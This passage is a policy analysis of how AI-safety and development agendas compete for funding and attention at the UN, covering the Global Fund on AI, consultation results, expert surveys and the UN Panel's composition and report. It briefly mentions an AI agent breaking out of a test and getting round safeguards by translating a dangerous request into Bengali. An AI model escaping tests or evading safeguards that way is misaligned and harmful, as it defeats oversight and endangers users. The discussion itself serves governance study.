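The main proposal for developing countries is the Global Fund on AI. A UN advisory body suggested such a fund in 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) explains how it could work. The fund would start with countries that have unreliable electricity, little computing power and few usable datasets. Over two to four years, it would pay for a minimum of skills, compute, data and models in each country. It would also pay for a national AI strategy, which 84 percent of the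 least developed countries lacked in 2024.

The 2025 plan put the initial cost at $1 billion to $3 billion. Guterres adopted the higher figure in a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, published by the United Nations. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million.

| Purpose | Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
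| Safety | UK AI Security Institute, 2026–2030 | £360 million (about $480 million) | Planned, including the October pledge |
| Safety | CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| Capacity | Global Fund on AI | $3 billion | Target |
| Capacity | UAE initiative for Africa | $1 billion | Announced |
| Capacity | African AI fund | $60 billion | Announced |

Which purpose has more money depends on whether announced funding is counted. The African fund alone would be far larger than what Britain and the United States together spend on testing, but the United Nations warned that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

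PM Global's *UAE launches $1 billion ‘AI for Development’ initiative* (2025) reports that the Abu Dhabi Exports Office will deliver the Emirati money. This suggests that some of it may be loans or may support sales by Emirati companies, so it is not directly comparable to a grant.

The Global Fund would also rely on voluntary contributions. One idea is for technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. An airline ticket charge has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, so very small charges can work, but companies may not volunteer to pay them. The Cali Fund, which asks companies that profit from genetic data to help pay for biodiversity, had collected $7,085 from three of them by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cali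 Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026).

None of this shows that safety institutes took the money. Britain funds its institute from a research budget of £58.5 billion over four years, and the original £240 million is about 0.4 percent of that. If ministers closed the institute, they would probably spend the savings on other British research rather than on computing power for Malawi.

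Domestic AI spending is more likely than safety spending to compete with help for poorer countries. According to the UK government, Britain's main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. That is more than four times the safety institute's enlarged budget. Stan (2026) reports in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* that Canada has raised its fund for AI computing to C$1 billion and will pay more when firms use Canadian-owned and Canadian-run computing. A finance minister who wanted to help poorer countries could find far more money in domestic AI programmes than in safety budgets.

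Direct competition for money is more likely inside the UN, where the sums are small. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) lists $8.6 million in total commitments by March 2026, for work that also includes digital public services and open-source software. The fund now seeks donations both for the UN Panel and for bringing people from developing countries to the Global Dialogue, so the two could compete for the same donor's money.

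Some critics argue that talk of existential risk creates hype, which draws investment into AI and distracts from its present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry about existential risk. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. That would be a reason to distrust the executives, whichever risks they talk about.

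### Measures that serve both agendas

Incident reporting would help with both catastrophic risk and harms in developing countries. One system could record both an AI agent that breaks out of a test and an algorithm that wrongly ends people's welfare payments in India, because investigators of either would need to know much the same things, including what the system did, who noticed and how long that took. But governments would have to define serious incidents broadly, because a definition limited to deaths and computer break-ins would probably exclude the welfare errors.

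Independent evaluation also helps address both catastrophic risks and other harms. According to the United Nations report, even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they have the same reason as Bangladesh to want results from someone other than the developer. Evaluators with access to a model can also check it for both deception and dangerous medical advice, if someone asks them to.

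Multilingual testing may be the best example of work that addresses both catastrophic risks and other harms. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Bengali is unsafe for Bengali speakers, and it also lets anyone with a translation tool get around the safeguards.

A broader argument is that work on present harms can itself reduce the risk of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways that social and political damage from existing AI could worsen other existential risks. The argument applies to harms such as disinformation, which could weaken a country's response to a pandemic, but not to harms such as a tool misjudging the weight of Kenyan cattle. The paper does not estimate the size of these effects.

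### Support for displaced workers

Other measures serve one agenda and barely affect the other. Retraining a call-centre worker in Manila does not change how dangerous a frontier model is, and testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons does not help the worker find a job. Labour ministries would usually run the retraining, so it would not take staff from frontier testing.

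People on both sides can therefore support displaced workers without giving anything up, but the danger is that nobody will make it a priority. The UN's 2025 financing plan says governments must invest in new skills for workers affected by automation, but the Global Fund would concentrate on countries with the least AI capacity. The Philippines may have more call-centre jobs at risk than those countries and still be a low priority for the fund.

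### Measures that set the agendas against each other

Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, argues that governments should address both kinds of risk rather than choose between them because resources are limited. This is sound advice for incident reporting, but it doesn't help with measures that reduce one danger by making another worse. Limits on open-weight models, export controls and slowing frontier development all reduce risk by withholding or delaying AI capabilities, and many developing countries are asking for more access to those capabilities. The agendas conflict far more over these measures than over public concern or the budgets of safety institutes.

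Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can take them back once they have been downloaded, and no rule about release can guarantee access for a hospital while denying it to a criminal. The UN's financing plan recommends open and shared models for places with few resources, partly because proprietary ones can carry substantial licence fees.

Some of the conflict over export controls comes from how governments write them. A rule that bars every foreigner from using a model excludes a Kenyan hospital along with a hostile army. If officials judged buyers by their intended use, the hospital could apply for access, though it would still need a foreign government's approval. A slowdown in frontier development would treat countries more equally if it applied to all the leading developers, but it would delay new benefits as well as job losses.

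The size of the conflict also depends on where governments set the limit. A ban on releasing the weights of models that give real help with biological weapons might cover only a few very large models today, and would leave a clinic free to use a small one that answers health questions in Hausa. But small models are improving, and if one that runs on the clinic's own computer could eventually give the same help with weapons, regulators would have to choose between letting everyone download it and keeping it from the clinic.

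## What governments, publics and experts in developing countries say they fear most

A regulator making that choice would want to know whether the clinic's patients fear a biological attack more than the loss of a useful model. This is hard to find out because several groups claim to speak for people in developing countries. Governments vote and make speeches at the UN, civil society coalitions publish demands, and experts answer surveys. Pollsters ask the public directly, but they rarely ask which AI danger worries people most.

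### The consultation before the Global Dialogue

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers of the Global Dialogue held a consultation open to governments, organisations and individuals. They had received 1,532 submissions when it closed on 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

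The contrast was soon being discussed in policy circles. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) asked participants in a July policy meeting how international groups should prioritise the two objectives (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The consultation form is not enough evidence to conclude that states want technology and everyone else wants protection.

The form listed the seven themes the General Assembly set for the Dialogue: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; capacity-building; AI's social, economic, cultural and other implications; interoperability; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. Respondents could tick up to four themes but did not rank them, so a theme presumably came "first" in a group if more members ticked it than any other theme.

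Someone who ticks four of seven boxes at random has a 57 percent chance of ticking any given box, so several themes can easily end up with similar totals. Suppose 90 percent of governments ticked capacity-building and 88 percent ticked safety, and the figures were reversed for companies. The two groups would have different first choices but almost identical views. ITU gave no percentages, so the real gap could be this small or much larger.

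The question was also about action rather than fear. It asked which themes reflected priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", as quoted in the OECD's (2026) submission. A health ministry might worry most about mistranslated prescriptions but still tick capacity-building, because it needs staff who can test the translation software.

The groups also don't correspond neatly to rich and poor countries. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). But Asia includes Japan and Singapore, and the governments that put capacity-building first may have included rich ones. ITU did not say what African civil society groups or low-income governments chose. Governments also sent only a small share of the submissions. If all 193 UN member states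 had sent one each, they would have accounted for about 13 percent of the total.

### What respondents meant by safety

Organisations that chose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" wanted different things from it. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, argued that trustworthiness requires democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical robustness. In its submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum, a similar coalition, wanted binding rules because it thought voluntary safety commitments had failed.

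CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, appears to have ticked the same box while warning against overly prescriptive regulation (CCIA, 2026). The European think tank CFG also ticked it and proposed that governments develop common ways to audit AI's effects on thinking, security and work.

| Organisation | Other themes it chose | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Global South Alliance | Social and other implications, interoperability, human rights | Agreed red lines and moratoria |
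| Global Digital Justice Forum | Capacity-building, social and other implications, human rights | Mandatory risk assessments and later audits |
| CCIA | Capacity-building, social and other implications, interoperability | Shared best practices and wider adoption |
| CFG | Interoperability, human rights, transparency | Common audit methods |

The Global South Alliance was one of four to tick safety, but it also told the organisers to move beyond the "narrow focus" on AI safety at past summits and to deal with existing harms rather than mainly "hypothetical future risks". Its tick is poor evidence that it wants catastrophic risks put first. Counting ticks would also miss the coalition's interest in capacity-building, which it did not tick but asked for elsewhere in its submission, including through the Global Fund on AI.

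Safety is less prominent in the Dialogue's outcome than in the consultation. The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. They mentioned weighing opportunities against risks and gave particular attention to protecting children, but did not list safety as a separate area. These were the co-chairs' observations, since the Dialogue does not negotiate a text.

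### What the civil society coalitions demanded

The Global South Alliance wanted governments to agree on "AI red lines", uses of AI that are unacceptable because of the risk to human rights, democracy or society's well-being. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses the same phrase but also covers engineered pandemics. Governments could accept the Alliance's red lines without limiting how capable frontier models become, because the Alliance defines red lines in terms of applications and practices.

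Both coalitions relied on a 2021 report by the UN human rights office, which recommended suspending the sale and use of high-risk AI systems until adequate safeguards exist, and banning uses incompatible with human rights law. The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted governments to adopt a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. It cited the International AI Safety Report in support, using evidence from the frontier-safety community to argue for much broader rules.

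These demands are in some ways stricter than the Finnish and Norwegian call, which focused on testing frontier models. The Forum also wanted risk assessments and audits of high-risk systems throughout the supply chain. A moratorium could protect people from a faulty welfare algorithm, but it might keep a useful diagnostic tool out of a clinic with no doctor. The Forum did not say how a government should weigh these two effects.

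The Alliance was also worried about "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental AI in countries that have no rules against it. Many of the coalitions' other concerns were about power and money. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they complained that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They wanted an end to this extraction, accountability for companies, fairer rules on data, and investment in public computing power. They also invoked common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate agreements under which richer countries carry more of the burden. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also includes labour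 protections.

Some of the harms they listed were not among the seven themes the form asked them to rank. The Alliance named the environment, children's education, jobs and the unequal effects of AI on women. After the Geneva meeting, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asked for the second Dialogue to prioritize AI's environmental footprint, arguing that it often falls on communities far from the people who benefit. The ranking could not have shown how many respondents shared this worry.

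The coalitions know a great deal about harms that officials overlook, but they are unelected, and their statements do not show how many people agree with them. They are also self-selected, since most people in their countries will never write to the UN about AI.

### The September speeches

Governments can at least claim a formal right to speak for their countries. Jahangir and Hendrix collected remarks from leaders at the General Assembly in September 2026. The table lists seven of these remarks and the danger each seems to imply.

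| Government | What its speaker said | Implied danger |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Every state should have a chance to shape the rules | Rules made by others |
| DR Congo | The digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide" | Being left behind |
| Bangladesh | Developing countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Being left behind |
| South Africa | Africa must have a stake in making the rules | Rules made by others, and minerals exported without local industry |
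| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models | Outside limits on national development |
| Türkiye | Countries should move faster towards a UN convention on AI | The lack of common law |
| Argentina | Governments should not regulate in advance | Officials with power over innovation |

Türkiye and Argentina are both middle-income countries, but Türkiye's president wanted a worldwide legal framework, while Argentina's preferred to offer companies tax incentives. No single AI policy could satisfy both. Barbados might support a convention it had helped to write, while India might object to one that restricted its models. Nigeria refused to give in to "paranoia", and Pakistan supported slowing AI under certain conditions.

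Many speakers wanted more say over AI or more access to it. For the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa, AI was also partly a dispute about who profits from the minerals they export. Congo supplies cobalt, and South Africa wanted more processing and technology development to take place in Africa.

None of the seven focused on loss of control or biological weapons in the remarks that Jahangir and Hendrix quote. That is weak evidence of indifference, because a leader has only a few minutes to cover wars, debt and climate as well as AI, and Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a sentence or two from each speech. Three days before its speech, South Africa had joined the Finnish and Norwegian call to control frontier AI. Türkiye had joined too, and Barbados co-hosted a summit on AI safety two months later. Bangladesh's delegate had spoken in Geneva about opaque systems that attackers could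 exploit, but in New York its prime minister talked about access.

The table also includes only one low-income country, DR Congo. Barbados often speaks for small island states, but the World Bank classifies it as high-income.

### A survey of 17 experts

Experts can say more about individual risks than a head of government can. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, part of a 2025/26 research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The study also included a literature review, and used Latin America as its main case and the African Union's members for comparison.

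Their general survey had 17 respondents, including diplomats, technical experts, academics and people from companies and civil society. Judging by the published averages, 11 of the 17 worked in Latin America or Africa. The team had particular trouble reaching African experts, some of whom did not reply or cancelled at the last minute. It also recruited few women.

Fourteen of the 17 respondents (82 percent) rated their worry about catastrophic AI risks at 6 or higher on a scale from 1 to 10. Even with a random sample of 17 people from a much larger group, the true share in that group could plausibly lie anywhere between about 57 and 96 percent. This sample was not random, and people who are already worried may be more willing to answer a survey about catastrophe.

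The respondents also rated seven risks by how severe the impact would be, how likely the risk was in their region within five years, and how well existing institutions could manage it. Military use ranked first for severity, and also when Ebner and colleagues combined severity with likelihood. In that combined ranking, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure came second, and disinformation and socioeconomic disruption tied for third. Hostility between states, loss of control and help with biological weapons took the last three places, in that order. When the team also included institutions' ability to cope, disinformation and socioeconomic disruption moved up to second place.

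Loss of control had the lowest severity rating of the seven categories, but 59 percent of respondents still rated its impact high or very high. The category included "malfunctioning", so some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary faulty system. In the interviews, experts used "lack of control" partly to mean that the public has no say over what a few companies build.

This broader meaning fits the respondents' explanation of how catastrophes happen. They blamed the combination of AI with weak institutions, military competition and concentrated corporate power, and rarely described AI as dangerous in itself. Nearly half mentioned weak governance when explaining how worried they were. Only diplomats said they were less worried because they trusted governments to manage the risks.

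Local conditions also influenced the answers, which included fears that a list drawn up in London or Geneva could easily miss. One interviewee in Latin America was particularly worried about armed groups using AI. Another thought people underrated biological risks, including AI helping to design new illegal drugs, but was less worried about jobs because large-scale automation would need too much energy.

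Two other sources give some idea of what African experts think. At a 2025 meeting covered in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), African participants called inclusion "existential" and worried that a shortage of computing power, talent and data in their languages would leave the continent sidelined. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input*, written after consultations with African experts, argues that AI's opportunities and challenges for Africans differ from those elsewhere. Experts weren't asked to rank inclusion against military use or catastrophe in either case, so these sources can't be used to check the Geneva results.

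If a larger survey confirmed those results, both main agendas would fit poorly with the experts' fears. The experts most feared military AI, which is outside the remit of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. AI help with biological weapons came last, though it was one of the first dangers that ministers named in Seoul.

### What opinion polls ask

The widest poll is the 2021 World Risk Poll, for which Gallup asked roughly 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. About four in ten expected it to help, and a little over a quarter expected harm. The poll included low-income countries, which most AI surveys leave out. But Gallup carried it out before the release of ChatGPT, when many respondents probably had little experience of AI.

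Newer polls cover fewer poor countries. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria but no low-income ones. In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of Americans had heard a lot about AI, compared with fewer than one in six people in India and Kenya. Such low awareness makes it hard to tell what worries people there most about AI.

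A 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that about three in five people in emerging economies trust AI, compared with about two in five in advanced ones. But the researchers recruited participants online, and people with internet access in poorer countries tend to be younger, richer and better educated than the rest of the population. People without access might trust AI less, or might never have thought about it.

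Greater trust would be consistent with governments' preference for capacity-building, but people can trust a chatbot and still fear losing their jobs to it. People answering these questions did not have to choose between catastrophe, unemployment and dependence on foreign companies.

### Whether governments and citizens want the same things

No one has asked a government and a representative sample of its citizens about the same list of dangers, so we can't tell whether their priorities match. The consultation is a poor substitute because its non-government groups included companies and universities, and most citizens did not take part.

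They may not disagree much about capacity-building. The Global Digital Justice Forum selected it, and the Global South Alliance wanted it funded. Aneja and Gupta are more sceptical, and criticise the Dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is always desirable and for discussing opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. In their view, this hides the question of who benefits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads.

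A deeper conflict of interest concerns governments' own use of AI. Aneja and Gupta observe that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue, and that participants seldom identified the governments responsible for harmful uses. Governments have little reason to name themselves as a danger at the UN, but the Indian claimants who wrongly lost their benefits might have put their own welfare office at the top of the list. The coalitions' proposed moratoria would restrict what governments buy and use, so civil society and governments probably disagree more about the moratoria than about funding for skills.

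Davies (2026) argues in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that publics around the world want to take part in the debate. A useful poll would need interviewers who speak local languages and reach people without internet access. They could describe situations instead of asking about "AI". For example, a clinic's diagnostic tool might stop working because a foreign government has cut it off, or an office might end someone's benefits and be unable to explain why. People who have never heard of a frontier model could still say which of these they most want their government to prevent.

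## Who sits on the expert bodies and whether it changes what they find

Until somebody runs such a poll, governments will mainly ask experts which AI dangers matter most, and the answers can shape an agenda directly. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that the Global Dialogue's new co-chairs use the UN Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the second meeting. If they do, delegates may never discuss a danger that the experts overlooked.

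One remedy is to appoint more experts from developing countries. This assumes that different experts would reach different conclusions, which is hard to test. But the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's assessment came out five months apart in 2026 and were written by different people, so comparing them gives some idea of whether the assumption holds.

### Who controls each body

A third expert body, the international network of AI safety institutes, works on methods for testing AI.

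| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | Network of safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | 29 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an adviser | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Each member government, for its own institute |
| Who pays | Britain, which commissions it | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Member governments, for their own institutes |
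| Who drafts | Yoshua Bengio and 33 writers | The 40 members, with help from three drafting staff | The institutes' staff |
| What it may study | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | How to measure and evaluate advanced AI |

The Safety Report began at Bletchley, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, shares the work.

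The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) lists advisers nominated by 29 countries. Eleven of these are developing countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the United States is not among the 29. The advisers give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. None of the 33 writers gave an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and only one, from Concordia AI in Beijing, worked for an organisation in a developing country. A Kenyan adviser can therefore object to a paragraph, but a writer at a university such as Oxford or Stanford is more likely to decide whether it changes.

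The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they adopted the current name, which drops "safety", and made Britain the coordinator, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

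The institutes' choice of what to test first can influence the agenda, and members bring national interests to the work. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that the network's preliminary consensus on automated testing reflected many of the American institute's efforts. It added that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Kenya is the only developing country that can advocate for its own interests as a member.

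The bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, Australia's nominee to the Safety Report came from the research agency CSIRO. Australia's member of the UN Panel also comes from CSIRO.

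### How the UN chose its 40 experts

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the UN Panel, and about one in 65 got a place. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. It allowed at most two people from any one nationality or affiliation and barred UN employees.

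Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names. The Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The other 72 member states did not vote.

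The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and warned against trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The objection was to the UN studying AI at all, and had little to do with which experts Guterres had picked. Ukraine did object to the Russian member, who is also a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote. China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

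Seventeen of the UN Panel's 40 members (43 percent) come from developing countries, based on the nationalities the UN lists. That share is only slightly higher than among the countries that nominated Safety Report advisers (38 percent), and far below developing countries' share of the world's population (about 83 percent). More importantly, UN Panel members write the panel's report, while advisers to the Safety Report only comment on it.

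The balance changes again if we count where members work. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, did this from public information.

| Place | Members the UN lists there | Members who work there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 |
| Austria | 1 | 2 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| All African countries | 8 | 3 |

The numbers depend partly on how one counts people with ties to two countries. Maria Ressa, for example, co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines and is a professor at Columbia University in New York. But the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that four African members work at universities outside Africa. The member from Senegal is at Princeton, the Egyptian at ETH Zurich, the Nigerian at a Canadian university, and the Burkinabè at the University of Luxembourg, though he also co-founded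 an AI centre in Burkina Faso. The three who work in Africa are Vukosi Marivate in South Africa, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

Kherroubi Garcia thinks these figures partly reflect Africa's brain drain, but argues that scientists who move abroad keep their backgrounds and that research benefits from the mix. They probably do keep what they know, but a job at Princeton may still influence which problems they can get grants, students and data for.

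Members' employers may matter as much as their countries. Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. According to their biographies, they work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Only two members have their main jobs at African universities.

### What changed from one report to the other

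The February 2026 Safety Report has 130 pages in its three main chapters, and the UN Panel's July report has 31 pages of findings. The table groups their sections by subject, with page counts taken from the contents lists to about the nearest half page.

| Subject | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works and what it can do | 28 pages (22%) | 5 pages (16%) |
| Cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI agents and loss of control | 22 pages (17%) | 4 pages (13%) |
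| Fake content, manipulation, human rights and democracy | 12 pages (9%) | 6.5 pages (21%) |
| Jobs and the economy | 5 pages (4%) | 1.5 pages (5%) |
| Personal autonomy, well-being, culture and children | 7 pages (5%) | 2 pages (6%) |
| Unreliable AI systems | 5 pages (4%) | No section |
| Concentration of AI and countries left out | No section | 4.5 pages (15%) |
| Uses in science, health, schools and farming | No section | 3 pages (10%) |
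| Testing, safeguards and governance | 50 pages (38%) | 4.5 pages (15%) |

The Panel gave about a quarter of its findings to two subjects that have no section in the Safety Report: who controls AI, and what AI could do for people in places such as rural clinics. It also gave proportionally more space to human rights than the Safety Report did. It made room mostly by cutting technical detail on how to manage risk, which a regulator might want.

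Both reports gave jobs almost the same small share, although job loss is one of the harms that developing countries raise most often. Cyberattacks, biological weapons, agents and loss of control got a slightly smaller share in the Panel's report, and the real drop is larger because the Panel's four pages on these risks also cover the environment. The Safety Report has seven pages on biological weapons, while the Panel covered them mainly in a short entry on gaps in the evidence, where it reported that AI is lowering the expertise needed but the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The Panel's mandate also excludes states' weapons programmes.

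The United Nations Panel spent fewer pages on loss of control than the Safety Report did, but was no less concerned about it. In the Safety Report, published in February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities" to escape human control, though they are improving in relevant areas. In July, the Panel found that the risk grows significantly as systems get more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. The Panel had newer evidence, since the Safety Report covered only research published before December 2025, but its finding still counts against the idea that experts from more countries would dismiss loss of control as a concern of rich countries.

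The two reports differ in scope as well as membership. The Safety Report's 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues dropped these in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN Panel's work. Much of the difference in subjects is therefore a division of labour. But a minister who reads only the Safety Report now learns less about ordinary harms than a year earlier.

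Agreement between the two reports is not always independent confirmation. The Panel cites the Safety Report for the "evidence dilemma", for example, and for the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A government that counts this as agreement between two expert bodies is partly counting the same judgement twice.

### How members' expertise gets into a report

The Panel's reference list contains some of the best evidence that membership matters. The Panel reported that more than 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems, though developers serve few of them. This estimate comes from a study co-written by Anna Korhonen, a member of the Panel. Another member, Tuka Alhanai, co-wrote a study the Panel cites on improving language models for African languages. The Panel's explanation of why AI writes fluent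 but false sentences comes from an article by Schölkopf and a co-author.

Experts tend to cite the research they know best, so the choice of experts affects the findings. But nationality is a poor guide to what they will contribute. Korhonen is Finnish and works at Cambridge, and Alhanai works in Abu Dhabi, yet both brought in research on languages that AI companies neglect. Appointing a specialist in neglected languages, of any nationality, to the next panel could do more for Tigrinya speakers than appointing an Ethiopian who works on robotics.

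Academic discipline may have a larger effect. Kherroubi Garcia found that the Panel has a clear bias towards computer science and engineering. Its other members include two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is the only member whose UN biography mentions economics. This may help explain why the Panel wrote so little about jobs, but the Safety Report gave jobs a similar share of its text even though the economist Daron Acemoglu is one of its senior advisers.

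Research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, supports the same conclusion. In 2016, Esteve Corbera and colleagues studied who wrote its volume on cutting emissions. They found lasting inequality between North and South, and that American and British institutions had trained many of the authors, including some from other countries. They doubted that authors from more countries would necessarily bring a wider range of views, because so many had similar training and careers.

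Some members of the UN Panel also trained in the United States. Juho Kim, who works in South Korea, has a doctorate from MIT, and Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico has one from Tulane University. Similar training does not prove that people share opinions, and Corbera's team studied careers and co-authorship, not whether other authors would have written something different. A researcher who returns home may also notice problems that former classmates in the United States never encounter.

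### The studies nobody has done

The UN Panel's mandate is to assess existing research, so even a perfectly representative panel would face a shortage of evidence. The Panel acknowledges that the evidence on AI's impacts is concentrated in "high-income, English-language contexts". Economic studies mostly cover the United States and Europe, and focus on digital tasks that are easy to measure. Tools for testing AI are concentrated in the same places and languages.

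The problem appears throughout the Panel's report. Its figure for adults who use chatbots for therapy or companionship, at least 24 percent, is for the United States, and its figures on what pupils expect from AI come from Europe. A health or education minister in Bangladesh can learn from these figures, but they don't show how people there use AI or what they expect from it.

A shortage of research on some regions can distort even a fair panel's conclusions. Suppose a panel calls a finding well supported once five good studies agree. If researchers publish 50 such studies a year on AI and jobs in rich countries, the panel can reach a conclusion in about five weeks. If they publish two a year on AI and jobs in Africa, it needs two and a half years, which is most of a UN Panel member's three-year term. Although the panel applies the same standard to both, for several editions its report will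 have a firm finding about rich countries but none about Africa.

Readers could mistake this missing evidence for evidence of safety. The UN Panel tried to prevent this by listing gaps in its evidence, but it can't fill them by itself because it reviews existing studies. The South Centre (2026) asked it to work out who benefits and who loses from the spread of AI infrastructure, and whether the economic gains come from replacing workers. The Panel can answer these questions only if somebody has already collected the data.

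Evidence does exist for some harms. The Panel reported that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also described a trial of AI maths tutoring with nearly a thousand pupils in Türkiye. Funding more such research would probably change future reports more than replacing a few members would.

Expert bodies could also accept more kinds of evidence. Where real-world data on future dangers is missing, the Safety Report accepts laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical analysis. A panel could likewise use complaints to regulators, audits and structured interviews as evidence of present harms in poorer countries, as long as it explained how strong each source was. Interviews with Kenyan herders, for example, were enough to show that the cattle tool had failed them.

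### The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

The day after the Geneva meeting ended, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complained that outsiders cannot check the Panel's independence, but did not accuse it of serving anyone's interests.

The Panel thanks its four donors by name but does not publish how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a body worried about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and the Omidyar Network, a private fund founded with technology wealth. Such money is hard to avoid in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published their critique, disclosed that it has also received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

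They also object to how the Panel handles evidence and disagreement. The Panel warns that developers test their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Its mandate includes documenting disagreements between scientists, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member is expected to endorse every point.

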